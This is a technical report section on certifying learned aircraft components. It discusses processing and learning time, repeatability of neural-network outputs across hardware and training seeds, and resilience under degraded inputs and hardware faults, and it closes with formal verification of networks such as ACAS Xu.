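Image fusion combines pictures from different sensors, such as a visible-light camera and an infrared one, into a single picture. In *Certifiable Artificial Intelligence Through Data Fusion*, Blasch, Bin and Liu (2021) compared several fusion methods and picked out two that generally performed well. One was anisotropic diffusion, a conventional technique that smooths a picture while keeping its edges, and the other used a neural network. At the first of three distances, the conventional method took 0.054 seconds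 and the network took 40.783 seconds, about 755 times as long.

| Quality score at the first distance (higher is better) | Anisotropic diffusion | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual information | 2.10 | 1.99 |
| Peak signal-to-noise ratio | 62.03 | 61.14 |
| Structural similarity | 1.54 | 1.44 |
| Gradient-based fusion performance | 0.39 | 0.47 |
| Standard deviation | 52.74 | 60.33 |
| Spatial frequency | 6.17 | 10.15 |

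Blasch and colleagues considered most of the scores relatively similar and described the choice as a trade-off between speed and accuracy. The table only partly supports this. Each method does better on three scores, and the network's largest lead is in spatial frequency. That lead reflects finer detail in the picture, which does not necessarily help anyone recognise an object.

An aircraft moving at 70 metres per second would travel 4 metres while the conventional method produced a picture, and nearly 3 kilometres while the network did. Within the braking system's 1.2 seconds, the conventional method could process 22 pictures one after another, but the network would not finish one. These comparisons are rough because Blasch and colleagues do not state what computer they used, and both methods might run much faster on other hardware.

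They suggest that fusion might be certifiable at distances below 4 kilometres. The limit is based only on how accuracy changes with distance, compared with using the visible-light picture alone. This notional example gives the greatest distance at which the output is accurate enough, but a user would also need the shortest distance at which it still arrives in time, which depends on response time. At 70 metres per second, an aircraft 4 kilometres from an object reaches it in 57 seconds, and the slow method would take 41 of those seconds.

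### Learning time for a frozen model

Learning time is almost no guide to the safety of a frozen model, because two networks with identical weights behave identically on the same hardware, even if one took an hour to train and the other a month. Wilkinson, Lynch and colleagues similarly concluded in *Verification of Adaptive Systems* (2016), a report for the FAA, that a system that learns only during development raises safety concerns like those of any other fixed design.

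Their example is a neural network that estimates how much fuel is in a tank. The developers trained it on data from a detailed model of the tank's sensors, checked it against other data and then froze its weights. Its estimates could still have been badly wrong between the test points, so the developers proved mathematically that its output there stayed within bounds. Wilkinson and colleagues also want makers to show that the training data are correct and complete, and that nothing can switch learning back on in service. None of this evidence depends on training time.

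Learning time still affects how quickly a maker can correct a fault. If airports start using a new kind of vehicle that the obstacle detector misses, the maker has to collect pictures, retrain the network and repeat the assurance work. Faster training shortens only the retraining, which may not be the longest step. Until all three are finished, operators must either switch the detector off or fly with a known weakness.

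### Controllers that learn in flight

When a controller has to adapt to damage, the pilot must cope until it has learned enough. Wilkinson and colleagues require that adaptation always be stable, without dangerous jolts, and that it be quick compared with other events, such as the pilot's inputs. These conditions conflict in many designs. A higher adaptation gain makes each error change the controller's parameters more, which speeds up adaptation but may make the aircraft respond violently in the meantime.

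A proof of stability does not settle the matter. In the simplest case, the error between the wanted and the actual response shrinks as

*e*(*t*) = *e*₀ · exp(−*t*/*τ*)

where *e*₀ is the error at the start and *τ* sets the speed. The error falls to 5 percent of its starting value after about 3*τ*. That is 1.5 seconds if *τ* is half a second, and two and a half minutes if *τ* is 50 seconds. The usual proof, named after the mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov, looks for a quantity that is positive whenever there is an error and always falls, rather like energy draining away. Here *e*² will do, and it works equally well for both controllers. Jacklin (2008), in *Closing the Certification Gaps in Adaptive Flight Control Software*, notes that such proofs show a system will settle but not how fast, and that slow learning could make a controller ineffective. They also need a mathematical model of the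 aircraft, which damage may make wrong.

Jacklin reports that fast convergence leads to instability when the measurements are noisy or the model leaves out some of the aircraft's behaviour. In quiet conditions, once the controller is nearly right, the algorithm has little error left to learn from and may start adjusting its weights to fit the noise. Engineers can add a small disturbance to keep it learning, though this makes control less steady, or they can stop the learning when the error is small. A convergence time is therefore of little use unless the maker also states the failure, the manoeuvre and the noise level in the test.

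Testing five values of each of ten parameters takes nearly 10 million simulations. NASA's Langley Research Center built a tool that instead finds the direction in which stability falls most quickly and searches there. Jacklin expected simulation to be a large part of any certification, but wanted to avoid choosing the gain by trial and error.

In NASA's flights with the modified F-15, the network's weights moved in the correct direction, and real turbulence and measurement noise did not harm the learning, according to John T. Bosworth's slides on NASA's adaptive-control research. These results are somewhat encouraging, but they are weaker evidence than showing that the weights reached good values by a deadline. When the network adapted to a simulated jammed stabilator, a movable tail surface, the aircraft also became prone to pilot-induced oscillation, in which the pilot's corrections fall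 out of step with the aircraft and make each swing larger. The pilot was learning to fly the aircraft with the simulated failure while the controller was changing how it flew.

NASA studied this interaction in ten flights of an F/A-18 in 2011. A NASA presentation on the project describes a much simpler adaptive controller that improved handling about as much as the earlier design. The flights also exposed several ways the pilot and controller could work against each other, and the engineers identified design changes to fix them. Tests that measure convergence time without a pilot could easily miss such problems.

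Wilkinson and colleagues suggest setting a maximum convergence time as a system requirement and using a runtime monitor to detect when the controller fails to converge. After such a failure, the system can return to a fixed value if the learned parameter only improves efficiency. But if the aircraft has lost part of a wing, the original controller may be unable to fly it, and there may be no safe fallback. They also suggest letting the network learn before it gets any control and then phasing it in smoothly. This shortens the wait when the network takes over, but the network cannot learn the effects of damage before the damage happens.

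One design they described, L1 adaptive control, separates the speed of adaptation from robustness, so hardware becomes the main limit on speed. Even so, they concluded that testing could not be the main basis for certifying an adaptive system, because its parameters can take infinitely many values. They wanted makers to prove the essential properties by analysis first.

### Products that start below standard

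In the 2021 slides, industry asked the FAA whether it could approve a product that starts below a 95 percent standard and improves with use. The slides also cover a product that meets the standard from the start. That case is easier, although continued learning could make the product worse.

A product that starts below standard carries extra risk with each use until it catches up, so the number of uses this takes matters. Suppose its error rate starts at 10 percent and falls steadily to the standard of 5 percent over its first 200 uses. It makes about five more errors than a product that met the standard throughout. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each learned separately would make about 5,000 extra errors, but only about five if the aircraft pooled their data and shared every improvement at once. The presenters also asked about this kind of pooled learning, done "in the cloud" with updates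 sent to the aircraft. Its weakness is that a bad update would reach every aircraft.

An average over the product's whole life might still meet the standard, but the passengers on the early flights would bear most of the risk. A better option for a product such as the obstacle detector is to collect data in service with the warnings switched off, retrain the model until it meets the standard, and then freeze it and seek approval. Learning time then adds expense and delay for the maker but exposes no one to a substandard product. This would not work for a controller meant to handle unforeseen damage, because it has to learn on the flight where the damage occurs.

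## Repeatability: running and training the system again

Freezing a model fixes its weights, but the same weights can give slightly different outputs on different computers, and training again on the same data gives different weights. "Repeatability" may refer to any of four questions, and each needs its own measure:

| Question | Measure |
|---|---|
| Does the same input give the same output on the same machine? | Bitwise match (every binary digit agrees) or, failing that, the largest difference |
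| Does it still do so on the aircraft's hardware? | Largest difference, and the disagreement rate: the share of inputs on which the development and deployed versions give different answers |
| Does retraining give an equivalent model? | Standard deviation of the scores across training runs, and the disagreement rate between the models |
| Can another team reproduce the test result? | Standard deviation between laboratories |

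### How the same network gives different outputs

Computers usually store a network's numbers in floating-point form, with a fixed number of significant digits, and round the result of every addition. The order of the additions can therefore change the total. In the common 32-bit format, 16,777,216 + 1 rounds back to 16,777,216, because the next number the format can hold is 16,777,218. Adding 1 to 16,777,216 twice therefore leaves it unchanged, but adding the two 1s together first and then adding the resulting 2 gives 16,777,218. Each value inside a network may be a sum of hundreds or thousands of products, so changing the order often changes its last few digits.

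A graphics processor (GPU) splits a long sum among many small units and then combines their partial sums. If it adds each partial sum as soon as it is ready, the order of addition can vary from run to run. Most GPU routines fix the order, but the software picks a routine to suit the size of the job. *On the Structure of Floating-Point Noise in Batch-Invariant GPU Matrix Multiplication* (2025) explains that a picture processed alone may go through a different routine from the same picture in a batch. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) reports that NVIDIA's matrix units round differently from one generation to the next, and that the company does not document how.

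Conde, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducible by Seed?*, tested these effects separately in six models that generate pictures from text. Every model produced an identical picture when they repeated a run exactly, but most pictures changed when they put the same request in a batch with others. None of 100 pictures from one model, Emu3.5, matched its single-request version, and their average structural similarity was 0.60, where 1 means identical. Another model gave identical pictures in two of the three number formats tested. Small differences can grow in these generators because they build a picture in many steps, each starting from the last. This makes them a harsher test than a detector, which usually makes one pass.

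Language models also work in many steps. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) reports that changing the batch size and the number and generation of GPUs moved the accuracy of one model, which used a 16-bit format, by up to nine percentage points. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) compared 12 such set-ups and found that 32-bit numbers made the results much more consistent.

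Developers can force a fixed order, but this slows the program somewhat. Intel guarantees identical results from its mathematics library only while the program, the type of processor instructions and the number of threads stay the same, and fixing the instructions can more than halve the library's speed. Rewriting GPU routines so that batch size doesn't affect the results reduces their matrix-multiplication speed by about 20 percent. An aircraft meets many of these conditions anyway, since its program and processor stay the same between approved changes and a detector can process one picture at a time. But the slowed system must still finish within its time limit, and the braking system has little time to spare.

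### Quantisation

Quantisation replaces floating-point numbers with small integers, often 8-bit ones, which can hold only 256 values. Adding integers involves no rounding, so the order of addition does not affect the result as long as the total does not overflow.

Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra (2026), in *INT8 Quantization Makes ARM Edge Inference Dispatch-Invariant*, ran a small vision network on four Raspberry Pi boards, which are cheap single-board computers. With 32-bit floating point, all four boards gave identical outputs when they used the same kind of software routines. Switching one board to a different set of routines changed the output for all 1,000 pictures but never the predicted label. On average, the first 15 of the 23 binary digits compared still agreed. With 8-bit integers, the outputs were identical across all boards and both sets of routines.

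This does not hold for all processors. Some Intel-type chips use an instruction that caps intermediate sums at 32,767. For example, 200 × 90 + 210 × 90 is 36,900, but the chip records 32,767. Which sums hit the cap depends on how the program groups the products, so the order matters again.

Quantisation also changes the model. The 8-bit version of the small network gave a different label from the floating-point version on 2.7 percent of pictures, and two larger networks differed on 8.0 and 6.8 percent. The small network's labels changed mostly in doubtful cases, where its average confidence was 0.42, compared with 0.83 for all pictures. Accuracy alone may not reveal such changes, because it stays the same if the new version corrects as many labels as it makes wrong.

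In an early trial, Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra requested one set of routines but the software silently ran the other, so they compared a program with itself and discarded the results. A maker who reports a perfect match between two configurations should check that both ran.

### From the training computer to the aircraft

*Formal description of ML models for unambiguous implementation* (2023) points out that the tools that move a network to its final hardware often make small changes to it. The paper describes the aim of the draft standard ARP6983 as exact reproduction of the trained model on the aircraft's computer. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe a looser requirement, that the model keep its performance after the transfer. They add that developers can check this only after combining the hardware and software, because tests of individual items do not show it.

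Exact reproduction is hard to achieve, so Valot, Fabre and colleagues (2025), in *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation*, propose leaving a margin instead. If the deployed output never differs from the trained model's output by more than some amount, the mean absolute error can grow by at most that amount. Their example is a network that estimates a helicopter's weight. Its mean absolute error was 0.053 and the limit was 0.07, which allows a difference of 0.017. R² had less room to spare and set the strictest limit, 0.008. They then compared outputs on 4,288 samples:

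| Version of the network | Largest difference from the trained model | Within 0.008? |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit floating point, on a processor for embedded systems | 0.0000007 | Yes |
| 16-bit floating point (FP16), on a server | 0.003 | Yes |
| 16-bit floating point with fewer digits (BF16), on a server | 0.02 | No |
| 16-bit integers, on a server | 0.0004 | Yes |
| 14-bit integers, on a server | 0.002 | Yes |
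| 12-bit integers, on a server | 0.02 | No |
| 10-bit integers, on a server | 0.03 | No |

The 0.008 limit looks too generous. The formula behind it uses the model's bias, an average in which errors in opposite directions cancel. To cover the worst case, in which every difference pushes an estimate further from the truth, the formula should use the mean absolute error. That lowers the limit to about 0.003, which makes FP16 a borderline case. The 32-bit version on the embedded processor still passes, with differences thousands of times smaller than the limit. These results rest on the largest differences observed, and other inputs might produce larger ones.

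Valot, Mechouche and colleagues (2026), in *Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator*, set a stricter requirement for a newer design of the weight estimator. Its deployed output must match the trained model's bit for bit. They reset the network's internal memory before each estimate so that one take-off cannot affect the next. They also require an average error below 3 percent of the maximum take-off weight, because matching the trained model exactly does not make the estimates accurate.

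The question of repeatability comes up again whenever a maker replaces an obsolete chip or updates a compiler. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA's guidance requires an analysis of which evidence the maker must produce again after such a change, and the earlier approval does not carry over automatically.

### Training again with another seed

Training usually starts from random weights and presents the examples in random order. A number called the seed determines both, so a different seed leads to a different model.

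Average scores often vary little between seeds when there is plenty of training data. *Order Matters* (2026) reports training four object detectors three times each on COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs, and they scored around 50 points with standard deviations of 0.06 to 0.15. The spread can be much wider with very few training examples. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026) found that the spread averaged 28 percent of the score across eight data sets. A set of aerial airport pictures was among the steadiest, at 12 to 14 percent.

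Both studies used three seeds, which is too few to estimate the spread of scores precisely. If they follow a bell curve, the true standard deviation could be anywhere from about half to six times the measured one.

Seed variance also limits which improvements a developer can trust. Two runs of the same set-up should differ by more than about 2.8 standard deviations only 5 percent of the time. *LUMA* (2026) applied this threshold to networks that label every pixel in an image. It came to 1.4 points on one data set and 0.3 on another, so a one-point gain between single runs could easily be luck on the first data set but probably not on the second.

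Models with nearly the same average accuracy can behave very differently. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, trained 50 copies of a vision network that differed only in their random seeds. On ordinary test pictures, the copies averaged 75.9 percent accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated pictures, the average fell to 19.7 percent and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. On average, two copies disagreed on 16 percent of the ordinary pictures and on 51 percent of a set showing objects in unusual settings. A copy's accuracy on ordinary pictures poorly predicted its accuracy on the altered ones.

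D'Amour and colleagues call the cause underspecification. The training data and method allow many models that do equally well on the usual test but behave differently elsewhere, and the seed determines which one the developer gets. The the size of the effect depends on the condition, and for altered brightness the standard deviation was only 0.3 points. A larger network first trained on a much bigger collection was more consistent, but pairs of copies still disagreed on 25 percent of the unusual pictures.

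Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, found an even sharper contrast when they trained ten small networks to read handwritten digits. They tested each network with a program that tries to prove that no change to a picture, up to a set size, can alter the network's answer. Accuracy averaged 99.5 percent, with a standard deviation of 0.06 percentage points. The proofs succeeded for an average of 54 percent of 100 pictures, with a standard deviation of 29 points. On pictures of frost on Mars, the standard deviations were 0.2 points for accuracy and up to 12 points for proofs.

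The contrast arises partly because Le and Cao stopped training each network once it reached a set accuracy. They also limited the program to five minutes per picture, so a missing proof does not mean that a harmful change exists. Even so, a maker who proved one network robust could not assume that the next training run would produce a similarly robust one.

### The proposal in *Confident AI*

Davis (2022), in *Confident AI*, makes repeatability the first of four principles for designing systems that people can have confidence in. The argument is that one training run is not enough to judge a method. If a classifier averages 85 percent with a standard deviation of 1 point, a single run could score anywhere from 82 to 88 percent. Davis recommends this procedure:

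1. Train each competing model many times with different seeds. Davis used 15 networks per model in earlier work.
2. Report the mean and standard deviation of the scores.
3. Use a paired t-test to check whether one model's advantage is larger than chance would readily explain.
4. Consider whether the advantage is big enough to matter in practice.

The fourth step is necessary because the test can detect very small differences. If the differences between 15 pairs of runs have a standard deviation of 1 point, an average gain of about half a point is statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level, but it might not be enough to justify a slower network.

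Davis lists three options for deployment: using the best single network, running all of them together, or training one new network to imitate the group. Each has a drawback in an aircraft. If the 15 networks are equally good and only luck in the test separates them, the best would typically score about 86.7 percent in the example above but 85 percent on new pictures, so its maker would need a fresh test set to get a fair score. Running all 15 on one processor would take about 15 times as long, which could be too slow for the braking system. The imitating network would be a new model and would need its own tests.

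The proposal is a good way to compare methods, but a regulator has to decide whether one particular model is good enough. If the requirement were 84 percent, the method in the example would pass on average but still produce a failing model about one time in six, so the evidence must come from the network that will be installed in the aircraft.

Seed variance is still useful to the maker. If the 15 networks agree by day but differ in fog, the training data do not determine how a network should respond to fog. The maker can then collect more pictures of fog and test the chosen network more thoroughly in those conditions. This seems a better use of the extra training than reporting an average.

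### Whether another team gets the same result

Two laboratories can test the same frozen model and get different scores. They may resize the pictures differently, use different software versions, or disagree about how closely a predicted box must fit a sign to count as a detection.

The European Defence Agency allows a reproduced result to be either identical or similar by a stated criterion, and proposes standard deviation as one measure. The usual method in measurement science separates two sources of variation:

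total variance = variance within a laboratory + variance between laboratories

Suppose three laboratories test the braking network and report recalls of 90.8, 90.1 and 89.2 percent. Each gets the same figure every time it repeats the test, so the variation within each laboratory is zero. The standard deviation between laboratories is 0.8 points, and one laboratory would fail the network against its 90 percent requirement. Repeating the test in a single laboratory would not reveal this difference. There seems to be no published comparison between laboratories for a learned aircraft component, although one would be cheap compared with flight tests.

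Laboratories can agree on a result that still depends on which test pictures were chosen. *VANTAGE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for models that interpret images and video, reports standard deviations below 0.5 points across repeated tests with three seeds, but warns that the choice of test items is the larger source of uncertainty. If a network has a recall of 90 percent, the recall measured on 1,000 independent, randomly chosen pictures of signs has a standard deviation of about 0.9 points, even if every laboratory processes the pictures identically.

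### Whether learned models are "non-deterministic"

The exact replays by Conde and colleagues suggest that this common objection is mostly wrong for frozen models. Bezzecchi and colleagues likewise describe the outputs of learned models as "neither random nor unpredictable". A frozen detector can therefore meet the DO-178C requirement for repeatable tests if its maker controls the hardware, software and batch size.

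A system that uses a frozen model can still produce different results from the same input. Suppose the braking system drops a picture whenever its processor is too busy. On one run, the network might detect a sign in six of the twelve pictures, enough to trigger an alert. On another run with the same video, the system might drop one of those six pictures and give no alert. Because the alert can vary even when the network is deterministic, the maker has to test the repeatability of the whole component under realistic processor loads.

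Determinism also makes errors systematic, as Pai notes, so running 1,000 pictures through the network ten times gives evidence about only 1,000 pictures. But it helps engineers after an incident, because they can replay a recorded picture, reproduce the miss and check whether a new version corrects it.

A deterministic system can also treat similar inputs differently. A detector with an alarm threshold of 0.5 might score one picture at 0.501 and a slightly darker one at 0.499, and it would raise an alarm for the first but not the second every time. Ordinary software has sharp boundaries too, such as a landing-gear horn that sounds below 500 feet. But engineers chose that boundary and can test both sides of it, while nobody can list all the boundaries in a network that processes camera images.

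### What repeatability adds to an approval

Manufacturers collect much of their evidence away from the aircraft, by running the system on faster computers with stored images. Repeatability determines how much of that evidence applies to the component that will fly. If that component's outputs match the development version's bit for bit, all of the development version's test results apply except those on timing.

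If the outputs do not match, the maker has to allow for the difference. Suppose the development version has a recall of 91 percent and the deployed version gives a different answer on 2 percent of the pictures that contain a sign. In the worst case, every change is a new miss and recall falls to 89 percent, below the requirement. The target for the whole component is much stricter, at 2 lost signs in 10,000, so a disagreement on 1 sign in 10,000 could use up half of that allowance. Rerunning the full test on the aircraft's own hardware would usually be simpler than arguing that such differences are harmless.

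A low standard deviation across seeds suggests that the training process is under control. This may help a maker who expects to issue many updates, though each retrained model still needs its own tests. Bezzecchi and colleagues note that a maker who wants credit for a training process that reliably produces safe models should also qualify the training tools under EASA's guidance. Repeatable results can still be wrong; for example, 15 networks trained on the same pictures may all miss the same grey van.

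## Resiliency: tests with degraded inputs and faults

Most tests described so far use clear pictures and working hardware. In service, spray covers lenses, cameras freeze and radiation corrupts memory. Engineers can cause these problems on purpose and record how far performance falls and how long it takes to recover.

A robust component keeps performing during a disturbance, while a resilient one may lose some performance gradually but then recovers. For example, a detector that works in heavy rain but never restarts after a brief power cut is robust to rain but not resilient to power cuts.

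The European Defence Agency, the FAA and EASA each define resilience differently, and some researchers use other measures. *MAVFI* (2021), a study of computing errors in small drones, measures resilience by flight time and the share of missions that succeed. A claim of "95 percent resilience" therefore means little unless the maker explains what the percentage measures.

### What to measure

| Measure | How engineers obtain it | What it can hide |
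|---|---|---|
| Performance retained | Score under a disturbance divided by the clear-weather score, at each severity | A poor clear-weather score |
| Smallest harmful disturbance | Increase the disturbance until the output becomes wrong | How often such disturbances occur |
| Dangerous share of faults | Dangerous outputs divided by faults injected | How often faults occur |
| Recovery time | Time from the start of the disturbance until performance meets the requirement again | How far performance fell |
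| Performance lost over time | Area between the normal and the actual performance curves | Whether the loss was short and deep or long and shallow |

The last measure combines depth and duration. If *P*₀ is normal performance and *P*(*t*) is performance at time *t*, then

performance lost = ∫ [*P*₀ − *P*(*t*)] d*t*

Suppose de-icing fluid splashes the camera of the braking system that looks for no-entry signs. The network's recall drops from 95 to 35 percent and stays there for 10 seconds while a heater clears the lens. It then climbs steadily back to 95 percent over the next 20 seconds. Recall is back at the required 90 percent after about 28 seconds, which is the recovery time. The loss over the full 30 seconds is

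60 × 10 + ½ × 60 × 20 = 1,200 percentage-point-seconds

This is equivalent to having no detector for about 13 seconds. The system kept 79 percent of its normal performance when measured over one minute and 99.6 percent when measured over an hour, so the maker should have to set the length of the measurement window before the test.

A thin film of dirt that held recall at 75 percent for a whole minute would also produce a loss of 1,200 percentage-point-seconds, but it would affect the crew very differently. If misses are independent, the rule of six detections in twelve pictures confirms about 99 percent of signs at 75 percent recall, but only 21 percent at 35 percent recall. Test reports therefore need to give the lowest performance reached as well as the area.

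### Corrupting the inputs

A graded corruption test goes like this:

1. Run the frozen model on clear pictures with known answers and record the score.
2. Choose disturbances that the operating domain allows, such as fog, glare and blur, and give each a scale of severity.
3. Apply every severity to the same pictures and run the model again.
4. Plot the score against severity and find where it falls below the requirement.
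5. Repeat part of the test with real degraded pictures, to check that the artificial ones are realistic.

Fog is convenient because a simple formula describes it. An object at distance *d* keeps a fraction exp(−*βd*) of its contrast, where *β* is the density of the fog and visibility is roughly 3/*β*. The braking system must detect a sign from 85 metres away, where the sign keeps 77 percent of its contrast when visibility is 1,000 metres, 43 percent at 300 metres and 8 percent at 100 metres.

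*Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation* (2026) applied ten levels of artificial fog to images from ground cameras that watch for drones. The detector's average precision, averaged over several thresholds for how closely a predicted box must fit the drone, fell by 96 percent from clear air to the thickest fog. Most of the loss occurred between light and moderate fog. A test at only one fog level could easily miss that drop, or detect it without showing where the safe limit lies.

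One kind of bad weather also says little about another. *AegisBench* (2026) tested detectors that search for people in pictures taken from the air, and reported the relative drop in recall:

(clear recall − degraded recall) / clear recall

Three detectors lost at most 11 percent of their recall in simulated rain and all of it in low light. This relative drop helps compare disturbances, but it can make a weak detector look good. A detector whose recall falls from 40 to 36 percent loses 10 percent of it, while one whose recall falls from 95 to 80 percent loses 16 percent but still finds more than twice as many people.

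Engineers can simulate sensor loss by blanking pictures or repeating old ones. For the braking system, with its 10 percent miss rate and independent misses, the effect of blank pictures is easy to calculate:

| Blank pictures out of twelve | Chance of losing a sign | Target of 2 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 in 10,000 | Met |
| 1 | 3 in 10,000 | Missed |
| 2 | 16 in 10,000 | Missed |
| 4 | 381 in 10,000 | Missed |

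A single blank picture makes the system miss the target, even though the network performs as well as before. The maker could either require six detections among the pictures that arrived and raise the camera's frame rate, or tell the crew that the alert is unavailable.

### Searching for the worst roll and contrast

In the corruption tests above, engineers choose the severities in advance. They can also let a program search for the mildest conditions that cause a failure. Theau and Ducoffe (2026), in *Robust Validation to Geometric Perturbations for Autonomous Pose Estimation*, did this at Airbus for a landing system. In that system, a network finds the four corners of the runway in a picture, and a geometric program calculates the aircraft's position from them. Theau and Ducoffe varied the camera's roll and the contrast in 100 pictures from LARDv2, a public collection of runway images, to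 simulate turbulence and changes in light.

For each picture, a program searched a permitted range of roll and contrast for the combination that gave the largest position error. The picture "survived" if that error stayed within 1,000 metres. A missed runway counted as an error of 5,000 metres. With roll of up to 10 degrees either way and contrast between 0.7 and 1.4 times normal, the best search pushed the median error past 1,000 metres within two seconds of computing, so at least half of the pictures did not survive a fairly ordinary combination of roll and contrast.

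Within about 2,600 metres of the runway, allowing a roll of around 15 degrees made nine pictures in ten fail, compared with about 30 degrees farther out. Theau and Ducoffe call the roll at which this happens the critical roll. It is a poor safety limit because nearly every picture has failed by then, and a maker would want to know the roll at which the first few fail. The threshold of 1,000 metres is also far too generous for a landing. The median error on undisturbed pictures was already about 200 metres.

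The comparison of search methods is probably the most useful result for a regulator. A common method follows the gradient, changing the roll in whichever direction increases the error fastest. It often got stuck and did worse than trying rolls at random. At most distances it could not make nine pictures in ten fail, even at 45 degrees. A maker who used only that method would have reported that the system tolerated any bank an airliner normally makes. The better method, GeoRobust, divides the range of conditions into boxes and keeps splitting those that might contain the worst case. Within ten rounds it narrowed the search to less than a fifth of the range.

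GeoRobust's guarantee depends on the error changing smoothly with roll and contrast. The error can jump if the network switches from one candidate runway to another, but Theau and Ducoffe assume that no such jumps occur. A search that finds no failures is therefore weaker than a proof. The test used single images, and Theau and Ducoffe plan to extend it to video.

### Injecting faults into the computer

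Cosmic radiation can flip a bit in a computer's memory, and the damage depends on which bit flips. In a 32-bit floating-point weight of 0.5, flipping the last bit changes the value by about 0.00000006, while flipping the highest exponent bit changes it to about 1.7 × 10^38. In an 8-bit integer weight, a flip can change the value by at most 128 steps, which is another advantage of quantisation.

A fault-injection test has five steps:

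1. Run the healthy model and save its answers.
2. Decide what kind of fault to imitate, and pick a location at random.
3. Flip the bit, or hold it at 0 or 1 to imitate permanent damage, and run the model again.
4. Sort the result into no effect, a tolerable error, a crash or a dangerous output.
5. Restore the model and repeat.

*Towards a Safety Case for Hardware Fault Tolerance in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) separates faults in weights from faults in the temporary values that pass between layers, and tests 500 sets of faults on 1,000 pictures each. To save time, it mostly flips sign and exponent bits, which is a good way to find serious failures but will produce a higher share of dangerous results than flips spread evenly over all bits.

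Most random faults do nothing. *Analyzing the Single Event Upset Vulnerability of Binarized Neural Networks* (2024) studied networks with one-bit weights on an FPGA and injected faults into the memory that configures the chip's circuits. About 93.6 percent of them never affected the output. The study found that about 16,000 injections gave trustworthy results, with a margin of error of 1 percentage point, against 1.9 million for every possible fault. For a share near one half, the usual formula is

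*n* ≈ *z*² × 0.25 / *E*²

where *E* is the margin and *z* is 2.58 for 99 percent confidence.

A margin of 1 percentage point is fine for estimating the share of harmless faults, but dangerous faults may be much rarer than 1 in 100. If 16,000 random injections produce no dangerous output, the 3/*n* rule gives 95 percent confidence that at most about 1 fault in 5,300 is dangerous. To get a rate per flight hour, the maker also needs to know how often faults happen. If radiation flipped a bit once in 10,000 flight hours, a dangerous output would occur at most about once in 53 million flight hours.

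*Analyzing and Improving Fault Tolerance of Learning-Based Navigation Systems* (2021) injected faults into a network that steers a drone through simulated indoor spaces and measured the effect on the whole flight. Flight quality fell as the share of faulty bits rose. Having 1 bit in 1,000 stuck at 1 during training severely reduced the distance the drone flew safely, while bits stuck at 0 did moderate harm. For a model already in use, permanent faults in the values passed between layers ruined the task because they affected every steering decision.

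The number format also mattered. The study compared 16-bit formats with 4, 7 and 10 bits for the whole-number part. Flipping the highest of these bits changes a value by 8 in the 4-bit version and by 512 in the 10-bit version, so faults can cause larger errors when a format has more range than the network needs.

Newer work simulates more realistic faults. Ordinary error-correcting memory repairs single flipped bits but usually not several at once. *A Radiation-Hardened, Fault-Aware Quantized Neural Network That Self-Heals* (2026) therefore simulates radiation strikes, 33 percent of which flip multiple neighbouring bits, with an average of 2.65 bits and a maximum of 256. It takes the 33 percent figure from another simulator, so the results still need to be checked against the aircraft's own chips. *Applying Reinforcement Learning to Protect Deep Neural Networks from Soft Errors* distinguishes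 functional, technical and physical fault injection. Functional injection uses platform-independent models, which suits early design but provides little information about the final hardware.

Random injection can also miss the worst faults. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spatiotemporal-Aware Bit-Flip Injection on DNN-based Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, searched for the most damaging bits in a car's driver-assistance networks and the worst moments to flip them. They found 29.56 times as many hazardous faults as the best existing method did. A maker can use such a search to decide which weights to protect, but the share of dangerous faults it finds can't go into a fault tree, because radiation flips bits at random.

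Recovery depends on where the fault is. A wrong temporary value usually disappears with the next picture, at least in a network without memory, but a corrupted weight stays wrong until the system reloads it. If a system checks its weights every 10 seconds and takes 1 second to reload them, an error could last 11 seconds. An aircraft taxiing at 30 knots covers 170 metres in that time, enough to pass a no-entry sign.

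### Proving that no input in a region causes an error

Corruption tests and fault injection cover only the cases that engineers run. Formal verification tries to prove mathematically that a property holds for every input in a stated region. The engineer defines the region by giving a range for each input variable, and describes a forbidden output. A program called a verifier then searches the region for an input that produces that output. It either finds one, proves that none exists, or runs out of time.

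The difficulty comes from the network's simple units. A typical one, called a ReLU, outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. Suppose a tiny detector raises an alarm when this score is above zero:

score = 3 × max(0, *x* − 0.5) − max(0, *x*)

Does it raise an alarm for every *x* from 0.8 to 1.0? A quick method bounds the two parts of the score separately. The first part lies between 0.9 and 1.5 and the second between 0.8 and 1.0. These bounds only place the score between −0.1 and 0.7, so they don't show whether the alarm always sounds. But both units are active throughout the region, so the score is 2*x* − 1.5. That lies between 0.1 and 0.5, so the alarm sounds for every *x* in the region.

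If a verifier can't determine whether a unit is active, it has to check both cases. With 300 undecided units there would be 2^300 combinations, so good verifiers use bounds to rule out most of them and split a unit into two cases only when necessary.

The standard test case is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its original lookup table took more than 2 gigabytes, and researchers replaced it with 45 neural networks that need less than 3 megabytes. Each network has 300 ReLUs and takes five inputs, such as the distance and angle to the other aircraft. It chooses between "clear of conflict" and weak or strong turns to the left or right. Earlier tests had used 1.5 million simulated encounters, which could not rule out bad answers in situations that were not simulated.

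*Reluplex* (2017) checked ten properties of these networks. For example, it proved that 42 of them never advise "clear of conflict" in specified cases where the other aircraft is directly ahead. Another property is a limit on the "clear of conflict" score when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. Proving it for 41 networks took about 110 hours, and the program timed out on the other four.

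Verifiers have become much faster. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that three verifiers answered all 186 questions about ACAS Xu, with a limit of 116 seconds for each question. They proved the property in 139 cases and found a counterexample in 47.

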